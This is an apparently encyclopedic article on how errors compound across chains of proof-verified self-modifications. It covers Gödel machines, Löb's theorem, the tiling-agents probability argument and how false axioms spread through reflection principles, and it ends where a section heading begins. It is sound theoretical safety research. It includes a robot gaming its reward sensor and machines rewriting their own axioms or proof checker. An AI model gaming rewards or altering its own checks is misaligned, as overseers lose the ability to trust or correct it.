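# Error accumulation across chains of proved self-modifications

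## What a proved self-modification is and what it assumes

A self-modifying program replaces part or all of its own code while it runs. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink, a computer scientist, recalls that programmers once wrote such code to save expensive memory, but mostly gave it up because it was error-prone. Artificial intelligence researchers are still interested in the idea because a program that can improve the part of itself that makes improvements could go through many versions without a human engineer at each step. It could also damage that part, and might then be unable to detect the damage. One proposed safeguard is to let the program change itself only after proving mathematically that the change is beneficial.

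Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Here the axioms describe the computer, the world around it, the program's goal and the program's own code. Each new version of the program, its successor, either inherits those axioms or replaces them. If an axiom is slightly wrong, or the program's proof checker has a bug, is the damage after a thousand rewrites the same as after one, a thousand times as large, or far larger? Is there a design in which the first version's guarantee still holds for the thousandth? The same questions arise if the program leaves its own code alone and builds a separate program to replace it, so both cases count as self-modification here.

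### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003) proposed the best-known design of this kind in *Gödel Machines*. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

A Gödel machine has a single life, divided into time steps from 1 to T. At each moment it has a state s (the contents of its memory) and faces an environment in some state Env. A utility function u measures how well things are going. In the usual case u is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life:

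u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E_μ is the average over the ways the environment might react, weighted by a probability distribution μ. The sum runs to the end of the machine's life, so the utility of a rewrite includes the effects of everything the rewritten program does later.

The initial code, p, has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which may be any existing learning algorithm and need not be good. The other is a proof searcher. A rewrite then happens in these steps:

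1. The proof searcher runs many small programs called proof techniques, each for a share of the time that depends on a weight fixed in advance. A proof technique builds a proof line by line, and each line is an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines by a rule of inference, or a direct reading of the machine's own memory.
2. The proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, a program called *switchprog*, into a reserved area of memory.
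3. It calls an instruction named check(), which looks at the last line of the proof and tests whether that line has the form of a *target theorem*: switching to *switchprog* at a stated time t₁ gives higher utility than carrying on as before.
4. If the line has that form and t₁ has not yet passed, check() changes a single bit, *switchbit*, from 0 to 1. It waits until t₁ is over and hands control to *switchprog*.
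5. *Switchprog* runs. It may overwrite everything in memory, including the proof searcher, apart from a few items such as the clock that the hardware keeps for itself.

In symbols the target theorem is

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". Both sides describe the same machine at the same moment in the same environment and differ in one bit. The comparison is for time t₁ because checking and switching take time, and it has to be correct when the switch happens. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine switches once it has proved that the change will not make things worse.

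The machine only has to prove which utility is greater, not calculate either one. It might prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the change, without calculating the exact gain. But it rejects any change that it cannot prove is an improvement, even if the change would be one.

Only the check() instruction can set *switchbit* or start *switchprog*, so every rewrite in the initial design has to pass through it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) accordingly classifies the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate" on self-modification. In 2013 Steunebrink described a working implementation as ongoing work, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the design as notoriously hard to implement. Researchers' knowledge of long chains of proved rewrites therefore comes mostly from theory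 and from systems that resemble a Gödel machine in some respect.

### Six kinds of axiom

The proof searcher can prove a target theorem only if its axioms cover everything that bears on future utility. Schmidhuber lists six kinds:

- **Hardware axioms** describe how the machine's state changes from one step to the next. In his example, a 64-bit instruction pointer goes up by one at each step unless another bit signals a jump.
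- **Reward axioms** fix the cost of each computation and each outward action, and the value of inputs that count as reward or punishment.
- **Environment axioms** restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be very loose (the world follows some computable probability distribution) or so strict that they make the world fully predictable.
- **Uncertainty and string manipulation axioms** supply ordinary arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and statistics. With them the machine can prove, say, that at some moment in the next 15,597 steps a certain input will have a probability above 0.998.
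- **Initial state axioms** record the contents of memory at the start, including the program p itself.
- **Utility axioms** define the overall goal, u.

The fifth kind requires the program to contain a full description of itself. The program can do this without circularity because it can include a routine that prints the whole program, including the routine.

One of the reward axioms shows how concrete these statements are. Suppose that only outside inputs can change bits 17 and 18 of the machine's memory. The axiom then reads: for all times t₁ < t₂ within the machine's life, if bits 17 and 18 are "11" at time t₂, then R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3, where R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward between the two times. Each arrival of the input "11" therefore adds 3 to the total reward.

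Besides its axioms, the machine uses statements about its own memory as premises without proving them. An instruction called state2theorem reads part of the memory and adds its contents to the proof as a theorem with a time label, which is how information from the environment enters the machine's reasoning. Some parts of memory change while the machine is reading them, so Schmidhuber does not let the instruction read those parts. The machine keeps adding premises of this kind for as long as it runs.

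### The optimality theorem and its condition

Schmidhuber's main result about rewrites is Theorem 4.1, the Global Optimality Theorem. It applies to any utility function that can be written down formally, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. Under these conditions, whenever the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, starting the present *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.

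The right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of leaving *switchbit* at 0. A machine that leaves it at 0 keeps searching, so this utility already includes the value of any better rewrite the search would reach. A proof that switching now beats waiting therefore covers all those alternatives, and the machine does not settle for the first small gain it finds. The switch is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would go on to find, and a much better program may exist that it would never reach.

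Consistency is a much weaker condition than truth. Logicians call a set of axioms sound if it proves only true statements. Sound axioms are always consistent, but axioms can be consistent without being true. For example, the axiom that memory changes only when an instruction changes it need not contradict the other axioms, but it is false of real computers, all of which make occasional errors.

Pure mathematics also has examples of consistent systems with false axioms. One, an exercise in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, is Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the new axiom is false, but the enlarged system is still consistent. If it were inconsistent, Peano arithmetic could refute the new axiom and so prove its own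 consistency, which a theorem of Gödel's rules out.

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its proof, read strictly, needs a stronger condition. Schmidhuber reasons that if the present *switchprog* were not the best choice, the searcher could not have proved that it was. This holds if the axioms prove no false target theorems, but consistency guarantees only that the machine cannot prove both a target theorem and its negation. Consistent axioms therefore make a rewrite optimal in the world as the axioms describe it, but true axioms are needed to ensure that it is optimal in the actual world. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) state this stronger requirement in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They study a close relative of the Gödel machine in which an untrusted component suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is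 at least as good as a default. If the proof fails a check, the agent takes the default. They conclude that the agent does at least as well as the default, as long as one believes that the theorems of its system are true.

Because physical hardware makes errors, Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine would treat every theorem as true only with some probability. This also avoids some contradictions, because a prediction made with probability 0.99 can turn out wrong and still be consistent with the axioms. However, the 0.99 itself comes from the axioms and can also be wrong.

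### What a set of axioms can prove about itself

Two theorems of logic limit how far a machine can establish the soundness of its own axioms. To state them, let F be a set of axioms with its rules of inference, and write F ⊢ A for "A is provable in F" and F ⊬ A for "A is not provable in F". Let ⊥ be a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1, and let Prov_F(⌜A⌝) be the formula in F's own language that expresses that A is provable in F. Here ⌜A⌝ is a code number for A, which lets arithmetic refer to sentences.

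**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, and a mechanical procedure can recognise its axioms, then F cannot prove that it is consistent:

F ⊬ ¬Prov_F(⌜⊥⌝)

**The reflection principle.** This is the claim that F is sound: whatever F proves is true. No formula in F's language can express truth for that whole language, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, logicians write the principle as a pattern with one instance for each sentence A:

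Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A

**Löb's theorem.** For a consistent F of the same kind and any sentence A, F proves the reflection principle for A exactly when it already proves A:

F ⊢ Prov_F(⌜A⌝) → A if and only if F ⊢ A

Martin Löb published this result in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls the case in which F already proves A trivial. Anyone who has a proof of A gains nothing from also knowing that A would be true if it had a proof. If F does not prove A, F cannot prove this conditional either. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which A is ⊥.

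A Gödel machine's axioms include arithmetic, so both theorems apply to it. The machine can still check any particular proof. But if its axioms are consistent, it cannot prove in advance that every sentence with a valid proof is true, which people assume when they rely on the machine. This limit is not evidence that the axioms are false. People can often prove a system consistent by using stronger axioms, although the same limit applies to those. A system's proof of its own consistency would not be very reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. The limit becomes a problem when a machine has to approve a successor that will act on proofs from the same axioms. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines run into it.

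### One proof for many rewrites

Schmidhuber holds that a proof of a target theorem covers more than one step in a chain of rewrites, because it automatically shows the rewrite to be good for all the later rewrites that it affects. This follows from his definition of utility. The left-hand side of the target theorem counts all reward to the end of the machine's life, including reward that depends on the successor's own rewrites. When readers asked him what stops a later change from being destructive, he answered that the machine makes the first change only if it has proved that change useful with all future changes taken into account.

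This guarantee is hard to obtain because it is so strong. The proof has to cover, at least in outline, the later behavior of a program that may reason quite differently from the current one. The guarantee also still depends just as much on the axioms. If an environment axiom is false, the first proof's conclusions may be false for the hundredth rewrite as well as the first.

The axioms can also be changed, because they and the proof searcher are part of the code. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same point in its own model, where the machine's changeable state includes both the proposed program and the proof searcher. This gives two cases, which affect the growth of errors differently.

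In the first case, the successor inherits the axioms unchanged, so a false axiom in version 1 is still present in version 1,000. The chain adds no new false axioms, but each version can act on the old one.

In the second case the rewrite replaces the axioms. In Schmidhuber's example, which is harmless, the machine saves time by replacing or supplementing its axioms with theorems that follow from them. Nothing new becomes provable, so if the old axioms were true, the new ones are too. But the target theorem requires only that switching raise utility according to the old axioms, so the new axioms need not follow from the old. A machine could in principle adopt an approximation that is slightly false by the old axioms, because reasoning with it is faster and the old axioms imply that the loss is small. Its successor would then use the approximation to judge the next rewrite.

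The machine may also change its utility function or its target theorem, but only if the new ones are provably better by the standard of the old. Schmidhuber uses this to answer the worry that a machine might give itself a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards. The swap would have to be provably better by the current function, and it would not be. The rule guards against drift from the original goal but does not test whether that goal was right. The machine may even delete its proof searcher if utility is higher without it, so a chain of proved rewrites can end in a program that no longer proves anything. Schmidhuber's example is an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible.

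### Where errors enter and how they might grow

An error can occur in three places. The first is the world model, which consists of the axioms about the hardware, the environment, the probabilities and the initial code, together with the memory readings that the machine accepts as theorems. An error in the world model is a false statement of fact.

The second is the utility function, including the part of the reward axioms that gives values to inputs. These are stipulations, so they cannot be false in the same way, but they can fail to match what the designers wanted. If "11" was supposed to mean that a robot had finished a job, but the robot finds another way to make its sensor send "11", the machine will correctly prove that this other way is worth 3 each time.

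The third assumption is that the checker works correctly. In Schmidhuber's design, a proof technique can alter a proof only through a few fixed instructions, each of which adds only an axiom, a legitimate inference or an observation. He concludes that an incorrect theorem cannot enter the proof, which makes verification trivial, so check() looks only at the last line. The proof's correctness therefore depends on the code of those instructions and the hardware that runs them. If the instruction that applies rules of inference had a bug, check() would not catch it, because it does not recheck the earlier lines.

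As for growth, let e₀ be the size of the initial error, measured for example in lost utility, and eₙ its size after n rewrites. Three patterns are possible:

| Pattern | Formula | After 100 rewrites | After 200 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | eₙ = e₀ | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Additive | eₙ = e₀ + n·d | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| Multiplicative | eₙ = e₀·kⁿ, with k > 1 | about 0.13 | about 17 |

The figures assume an initial error of 0.001, an addition d of 0.001 per rewrite in the second row and a growth factor k of 1.05 in the third. The additive and multiplicative patterns are hard to tell apart after 100 rewrites, but after 200 the multiplicative error is more than 80 times the additive one. The error over a short run of rewrites may therefore be a poor guide to the error over a long run.

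The pattern also depends on what one counts. The number of false axioms can stay constant while the loss they cause keeps growing. Sometimes the quantity of interest is the chance that anything has gone wrong at all. If each rewrite independently has a probability p of introducing a fatal error, the chance that the program is still intact after n rewrites is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of failure at first grows roughly as n·p. But a doubtful axiom that all the versions share is either true for all of them or false for all of them, so if the probability that it is false is p at the start, it is still p after a thousand rewrites.

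## The probability argument for proof over many modifications

A small risk of fatal error may be acceptable for a program that rewrites itself once, but the same risk at every rewrite is too high for a program that expects to rewrite itself a thousand times. If each rewrite has an independent 0.001 chance of a fatal error, the program survives 1,000 rewrites with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and 10,000 rewrites with probability about 0.00005. For a 99 percent chance of surviving n rewrites, the risk per rewrite can be at most about 0.01/n, which is one in 100 million for a million rewrites and one in 100 billion for a billion.

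### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument the main reason for studying proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) announced a draft paper, based on work with his colleague Herreshoff, about "tiling" agents, which approve successors that are built like themselves and approve such successors in turn. He wanted the total probability of catastrophe to have no significant "conditionally independent component" for each self-modification, but he did not promise absolute safety.

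The phrase is easier to follow in symbols. Let A be the event that the axioms are true, and let ε be the chance that a given rewrite is fatal even though the axioms are true and all earlier rewrites went well. Then

P(the chain survives n rewrites) ≥ P(A) · (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the axioms are true, a valid proof reduces ε, the chance that a given rewrite fails, to the chance of a fault in the checking. With P(A) = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻¹², the probability that a billion rewrites all succeed is at least about 0.998. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the lower bound is practically zero, even if the axioms are certain to be true.

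Yudkowsky limited the claim to rewrites that take place inside a computer chip, which is close to deterministic, and he thought proof appropriate only for certain kinds of change at some stages of development. His example of a dangerous change was editing code that affects how the program represents or interprets its goals. In a comment under the post, he said he was thinking of "a billion successive self-modifications".

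Yudkowsky defended the argument in person that October, in a discussion transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, suspected him of distrusting all statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted them within the conditions they covered. If 1,000 draws from a barrel produced no failures, and the draws were independent and came from the same distribution, he would put the risk of failure on the next draw below one in 1,000. But a program that has changed itself may meet situations unlike any in its tests, and a guarantee based on those tests would not cover them.

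Even if test cases and later cases come from the same distribution, testing falls far short of what a long chain needs. A thousand trials without a failure support a risk of roughly 0.001 per rewrite, which leaves a chain of 1,000 rewrites with a 0.37 probability of having no errors. Supporting a risk of one in 100 billion would take something like 100 billion trials for each rewrite.

Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the program's reasoning, for example that it would keep updating its beliefs in approximately the right way. Its beliefs about the outside world would remain probabilistic rather than proved, because he thought logic described the world badly. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, expected a safe system to combine proofs of some properties with statistical tests and redundant hardware.

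### Shared premises and new premises

How much proof helps depends on how far the proofs share their premises. If they all rest on one set of premises (axioms and memory readings) with a 0.001 chance of containing a fatal falsehood, the chain's risk from those premises stays at 0.001 at any length. Suppose each rewrite also adds one premise, with its own independent 0.001 chance of being false and fatal. After 1,000 rewrites, the probability that none of the added premises is false and fatal is 0.37 again, although every proof is valid.

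Intermediate cases are probably more realistic. The table gives the probability of survival when the chain starts with one shared set of premises at a risk of 0.001 and adds others at the same risk:

| Rewrites | New premise at every rewrite | New premise every 100 rewrites | No new premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
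| 1,000,000 | effectively 0 | 0.00005 | 0.999 |

The exponent is the number of separate premises, so adding premises less often only delays the decline. A Gödel machine does not belong in the last column, because it keeps adding memory readings and may adopt approximations, any of which can be false independently. The 0.001 is only an illustration, and realistic figures would have to come from the failure record of verified software.

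Sharing premises makes a chain less likely to contain a proof with a false premise, but it does not make any single proof more reliable. In a chain of 1,000 proofs, each depending on one premise with a 0.001 chance of being false, an average of one proof has a false premise, whether or not the proofs share it. If the premises are independent, about 63 percent of chains contain at least one such proof. If all the proofs share one premise, only 0.1 percent of chains do, but in those chains all 1,000 proofs have a false premise. Sharing is a good choice when a single failure would be fatal, but a worse one when the program could recover from an isolated failure, because a false shared premise affects every later version.

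Premises also do not stay shared automatically. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property rarely persists through self-modification in isolation, because every other property used to argue that it persists must persist too.

### Does the risk stay the same at each step?

Whether or not the rewrites are independent, the probability of surviving n of them is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pₖ is the chance that rewrite k is fatal given that all the earlier ones succeeded. The figure of 0.37 is correct if each of these chances stays at 0.001, but they might not.

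The risk per rewrite might fall over time. Jonah Sinick, who criticized MIRI's research in the comments under Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2 percent over any number of rewrites. A chain has some chance of lasting forever exactly when its risks are all below 1 and have a finite sum. Risks that fall more slowly also help. If the risk at rewrite k is 0.01/k, the sum is infinite and the chain must eventually fail, but it has a 0.81 chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

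Another commenter asked what would make the risks fall. Sinick answered that he expected an AI's goals to stabilize similarly to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time before its growth became much steadier. The analogy is weak support for expecting the risks to fall. A more capable version might well check its changes better, but it might also attempt harder ones. Some designers of self-rewriting agents deliberately make the permitted risks fall by giving each successive test a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

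The risk per rewrite might also rise. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, compares software bugs to mutations. Bugs that do not hurt performance are hard to detect, so they may build on one another over generations until the program breaks down or misjudges the quality of its successors. He offers no measurements, but the effect could be large. At a constant risk of 0.001 per rewrite, a chain has even odds of surviving about 690 rewrites. If the risk starts there and grows by 1 percent with each rewrite, it has even odds of surviving only about 210.

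Failures can share a cause even when the rewrites are not proved. Suppose a program vets every rewrite with the same procedure, whose failure rate is constant but unknown. An observer who starts out treating every rate as equally likely (a uniform prior) and then sees 1,000 successes should give the next 1,000 rewrites a 0.50 chance of all succeeding, by Laplace's rule of succession. For the next million, the chance is about 0.001. Both chances are higher than they would be if each rewrite had a known, independent 0.001 risk of failure, but the second is still very low.

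Steinhardt suggested creating such correlations deliberately, using a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Benja Fallenstein, the co-author with Soares of the 2014 work on self-reference, spelled out how this might work, in a mirror-image version where the expected value never falls:

1. Give the program a quality score X between 0 and 1, where 0 means a catastrophe from which it cannot recover.
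2. Allow only rewrites after which the expected score is at least as high as the present one.
3. Since X is never above 1, the probability that X is still above 0 after n rewrites is at least the expected value of X, which is at least the starting score.

A program that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 0.99 chance of never reaching 0, even if each rewrite is risky. Fallenstein doubted that this solved anything, because it restated the goal without showing how to reach it. Steinhardt thought the restatement was still useful because it suggested a rule under which a program takes a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks enough to compensate.

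Yudkowsky asked where the guarantee for each step would come from, given that a change of context invalidates ordinary test results. The question is fair, but a version of it also applies to proof. A program that derives all its expected scores from one trusted model relies on a shared premise, like a set of axioms, while a program that makes a fresh estimate each time may add a new error each time. The probability argument therefore supports any method whose possible errors are shared across rewrites, and formal proof is only the clearest example. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote that the eventual solution might not use theorems and might only have "logic-like properties".

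The calculation also treats every failure as permanent. If a working program instead breaks with probability 0.001 at each step and a broken one repairs itself with probability 0.1, the program is broken only about 1 percent of the time in the long run. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky accepted that programs can often recover from false beliefs, because those beliefs lead to failed predictions that the healthy parts of the system can notice. He did not expect the same recovery from errors in goals. If a tenth of the utility function changes, nothing in the outside world contradicts the change, and the other nine tenths have no obvious way to detect it. This makes the repeated-risk argument much stronger for errors in the utility function than for errors in the world model.

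### Could careful ordinary reasoning be enough?

Steinhardt and Fallenstein argued about this at length later in 2013, in the comments under Muehlhauser's *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013), a post on why theoretical research is often slow. Steinhardt began with his own research on verifying systems that behave randomly. Paul Christiano, whose work on probability and logic the post had praised, defended the study of self-reference. Fallenstein, whom Steinhardt greeted by name in his answer, raised the challenge about "billions" of changes. This challenge is easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's remark about a billion modifications from the earlier discussion.

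Steinhardt objected that people already predict their own and others' behavior fairly reliably without formal proofs, and he saw no clear reason why an AI should be different. Another participant replied that "fairly reliably" is good enough only when a mistake spoils a single decision, as a wrong prediction about one situation does. A wrong prediction about a change to the decision procedure affects every decision that follows.

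Fallenstein then asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a copy of his brain running as software. The copy tries to become superintelligent without losing its values by making billions of mostly small changes to itself, and it uses careful human reasoning to decide which changes are safe. Fallenstein expected that the copy would end up with very different values or stop working, unless it worked out how much confidence each change required, found that it could not reach that level, and gave up long before the billionth change. The only way Fallenstein knew to reach that level for most of the changes was formally verified proof.

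The second outcome partly supports the objection that no sensible program would attempt so many rewrites. Nobody in the exchange gave evidence that self-improvement needs billions of them, and the argument is weak for short chains. At a risk of one in 100,000 per rewrite, a program survives 100 rewrites with probability 0.999. But merging many small edits into a few large rewrites does not by itself help, because each large rewrite carries the combined risk of its edits.

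Yudkowsky distinguished changing the code from learning within a fixed algorithm, and applied the argument only to changes with enough freedom to warp the system permanently. This distinction bears on Steinhardt's remark that learning algorithms modify themselves all the time, which might otherwise suggest that huge numbers of unproved modifications are harmless.

Steinhardt accepted some uses of proof. He suggested that a program could choose changes that are easy to verify, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and checking the transitions between them. Fallenstein answered that MIRI also started from the rule that each change must come with a proof. The difficulty was that nobody approving version 1 can examine the design of version 1,000,000, which a far more capable predecessor will have built. The approval has to rest on a general reason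 to trust how each version chooses the next.

By the end they had narrowed the dispute. Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt thought human reasoning could not safely carry out such a chain, but that the existence of human reasoning made some other safe, less logical method likely. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein could imagine such a method but did not think it very likely, and doubted that ordinary AI research would find it by accident.

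## What a false axiom does to later proofs

The probability argument treats a false axiom as either fatal or harmless, but which one it is depends partly on how later rewrites change the axioms around it. If a successor keeps the axioms as they are or adds new vocabulary, it can't prove any new falsehoods in the old language. If it adds a statement that the old axioms are trustworthy, or adds readings of its own memory and inputs, every statement can become provable.

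### Keeping the axioms unchanged

If every version uses the same axioms and rules of inference, version 1,000 can prove exactly what version 1 could have proved with enough time. The set of provable falsehoods therefore stays the same, although more decisions can come to depend on them.

The earlier robot's axioms add 3 to its reward for every input "11". If bumping into a doorframe triggers this input and does damage worth 1, a rewrite that makes the robot bump into the doorframe one more time loses 1, but the robot can validly prove from its axioms that the rewrite gains 3. After ten such rewrites, the total is +30 according to the axioms and −10 in reality. The gap widens by 4 with each rewrite, which is the additive pattern.

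That pattern comes from the example, not from logic. If the first rewrite caused one bump and each later one caused twice as many as the one before, ten rewrites would cause 1,023 bumps. The axioms would then give a total of +3,069 instead of the true −1,023, although only one axiom is false, as before.

Later versions can also do more harm because they search faster. A slow proof searcher cannot feasibly find the proof of a false target theorem if the shortest one has a billion lines. A rewrite that speeds up the search may be an improvement in every other respect, but it can make finding that proof feasible.

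### Adding new vocabulary

A conservative extension adds to a system without letting it prove anything new in its old language. Definitions are the simplest example. If a system gains a symbol for "prime number", any proof that uses the symbol can be rewritten with the definition in its place.

Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, use a less obvious example, the system ACA₀, which adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) the ability to reason about sets of numbers but proves exactly the same statements about numbers alone. Any structure that satisfies the axioms of PA can be made to satisfy ACA₀, without changing its numbers, by adding as its "sets" all the collections that a formula of arithmetic can define. If PA cannot prove a statement about numbers, the statement fails in some structure that satisfies PA. It still fails after the sets are added, so ACA₀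 cannot prove it either.

A conservative extension adds no false theorems in the old language, even if one of the old axioms is false. This holds for chains of any length. If each of 1,000 rewrites makes a conservative extension, any statement in the original language that the last version can prove is also provable in the version before it, and so on back to the original.

Theorem provers, programs that construct or check formal proofs, already separate safe additions from risky ones. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar work with a formal copy of higher-order logic inside the prover HOL4. A theory in this copy can grow through five kinds of update. Four declare or define types and constants, and a theorem guarantees that the enlarged theory still has an interpretation that makes its axioms true. The fifth adds an arbitrary new axiom, and their method does not support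 it because such updates are "not sound in general".

A conservative extension leaves the theorems in the old language unchanged. But if a later rewrite restates the utility function in the new vocabulary, a badly chosen definition would change what the machine pursues.

### Adding trust in the old axioms

People who accept a set of axioms usually also accept that whatever follows from them is true. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, study this step formally for theories of arithmetic. They make two assumptions about what accepting a theory commits a person to:

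- If one theory can efficiently translate another's proofs into its own, its commitments include the other's.
- If a very weak theory can verify that every numerical instance of a formula is an axiom, the commitments include the general statement.

These imply that the commitments include a form of the theory's reflection principle. The same reasoning then applies to the enlarged theory, and so on.

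For a sound theory this addition is harmless, because the reflection principle is true. For an unsound theory it can be disastrous. Let T be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". As explained earlier, T is consistent if PA is, although its extra axiom is then false. Adding T's reflection principle produces a contradiction in five steps:

1. The extra axiom gives T ⊢ Prov_PA(⌜⊥⌝).
2. T contains all the axioms of PA, so every proof in PA is also a proof in T. T can prove this simple fact, which gives T ⊢ Prov_PA(⌜⊥⌝) → Prov_T(⌜⊥⌝).
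3. Together these give T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜⊥⌝). T is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent.
4. The reflection principle for T has an instance for every sentence. The instance for ⊥ is Prov_T(⌜⊥⌝) → ⊥.
5. Lines 3 and 4 give ⊥.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction proves every statement, which logicians call explosion. Suppose a system proves both P and not-P, and let B be any statement. "P or B" follows from P. Since not-P rules out the first option, B follows. Let B be the target theorem for a rewrite that erases the machine's memory. The proof is formally valid and ends in the target theorem, so the checker accepts the rewrite. The system can also prove the negation of B, but the checker does not test for that.

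Tests would not have exposed the problem in T beforehand. Its false axiom amounts to the claim that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually halts. No finite run can refute this, because the search might still halt later. For each number of steps, T correctly proves that the search has not halted by then.

### How long the contradiction can take to appear

A more cautious machine might add only Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, at each rewrite. Con(T) is the single instance of reflection in step 4. Adding it to T already causes a contradiction, but other false axioms allow a long delay before one appears.

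Let B₁ be "PA is inconsistent" and B₂ be "PA proves B₁". Assume that PA is sound, so both are false, and start with PA plus the axiom B₂.

- **First addition.** Given PA, the consistency statement for these axioms is equivalent to not-B₁. This does not contradict B₂. If it did, PA would prove "B₂ implies B₁", and by Löb's theorem PA would then prove B₁, which is false.
- **Second addition.** The next consistency statement is that PA together with B₂ and not-B₁ is consistent, which means that PA does not prove "B₂ implies B₁". By Löb's theorem, which PA can prove about itself, this is equivalent to PA not proving B₁. That is the negation of B₂, so the axioms are now inconsistent.

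Let B₃ be "PA proves B₂", and so on. A machine that starts with PA plus B₁₀₀₀ can add 999 consistency statements without a contradiction, but the thousandth makes its axioms inconsistent. Adding the full reflection principle instead leads to a contradiction within a single rewrite, because it turns "PA proves B₉₉₉" into B₉₉₉, that into B₉₉₈, and eventually reaches ⊥.

As consistency statements are added, the theory also proves more false statements before the contradiction appears. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, cite a theorem by the logician Craig Smoryński about adding Con(T) to a consistent theory T. The enlarged theory proves new halting statements, which say that some computation halts, exactly when T is not Σ₁-sound, meaning that T already proves a false halting statement. The new statements must be false too, because T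 can prove every true halting statement by working through the computation. Kogure and Kurahashi extend the result to every later step, so each further consistency statement adds new false halting statements as long as the theory remains consistent.

Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy proved in 1968 that a Σ₁-sound theory remains Σ₁-sound after it gains its own reflection principle. Adding the principle to a theory that is not Σ₁-sound, however, makes its errors worse. Halting statements also matter in practice because a program that reasons about programs may need to determine whether a successor will ever finish a task.

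### The progressions of Turing and Feferman

Alan Turing studied repeated additions of this kind in 1939. In the version described by Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, the sequence starts with a theory T and adds a consistency statement at each step:

T₀ = T, Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ)

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, each theory in the sequence is strictly stronger than the one before, as long as the sequence stays consistent. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) therefore starts the sequence from a Σ₁-sound theory.

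The sequence can continue past all the finite steps. The theory T_ω combines everything in T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, and T_ω₊₁ adds the consistency of T_ω. Positions in such a sequence are called ordinals. Turing proved that if every number has some mechanically checkable property, the sequence starting from PA can be described in a way that makes this fact provable at step ω + 1. He himself called the result "of no value". As Walsh explains, the fact is encoded in a contrived description of the theory and does not come from the consistency statements, so the result is not a way to learn new truths by repeatedly adding trust.

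In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statements with a stronger reflection principle and showed that such sequences can reach every true statement of arithmetic. Pakhomov and colleagues give a short proof, which also shows how an error can enter a sequence that starts from sound axioms:

1. For any statement φ of arithmetic, they construct an ordering L of numbers. ACA₀ proves that L is a well-order, meaning that every nonempty set of its elements has a first element, if and only if φ holds.
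2. Adding reflection repeatedly along L, and then once more, yields a proof of the induction principle for L.
3. Induction for L is enough to prove φ, because ACA₀ with the axiom "L is a well-order" is a conservative extension of PA with induction for L.

None of these steps uses the truth of φ. If φ is false, L is not a well-order, and the same construction still proves φ from a sound starting point. When a machine adds an infinite series of reflection principles in one rewrite, the ordering it follows must therefore also be a well-order. A chain of 1,000 rewrites that each add one principle avoids this danger because its steps are numbered by finite numbers.

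A consistent system cannot prove its own reflection principle, so adding the principle always requires a new assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain reflection for their copy of higher-order logic by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. They cannot use that assumption again inside the copy to justify a further copy, so for repeated use they assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

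### Adding observations

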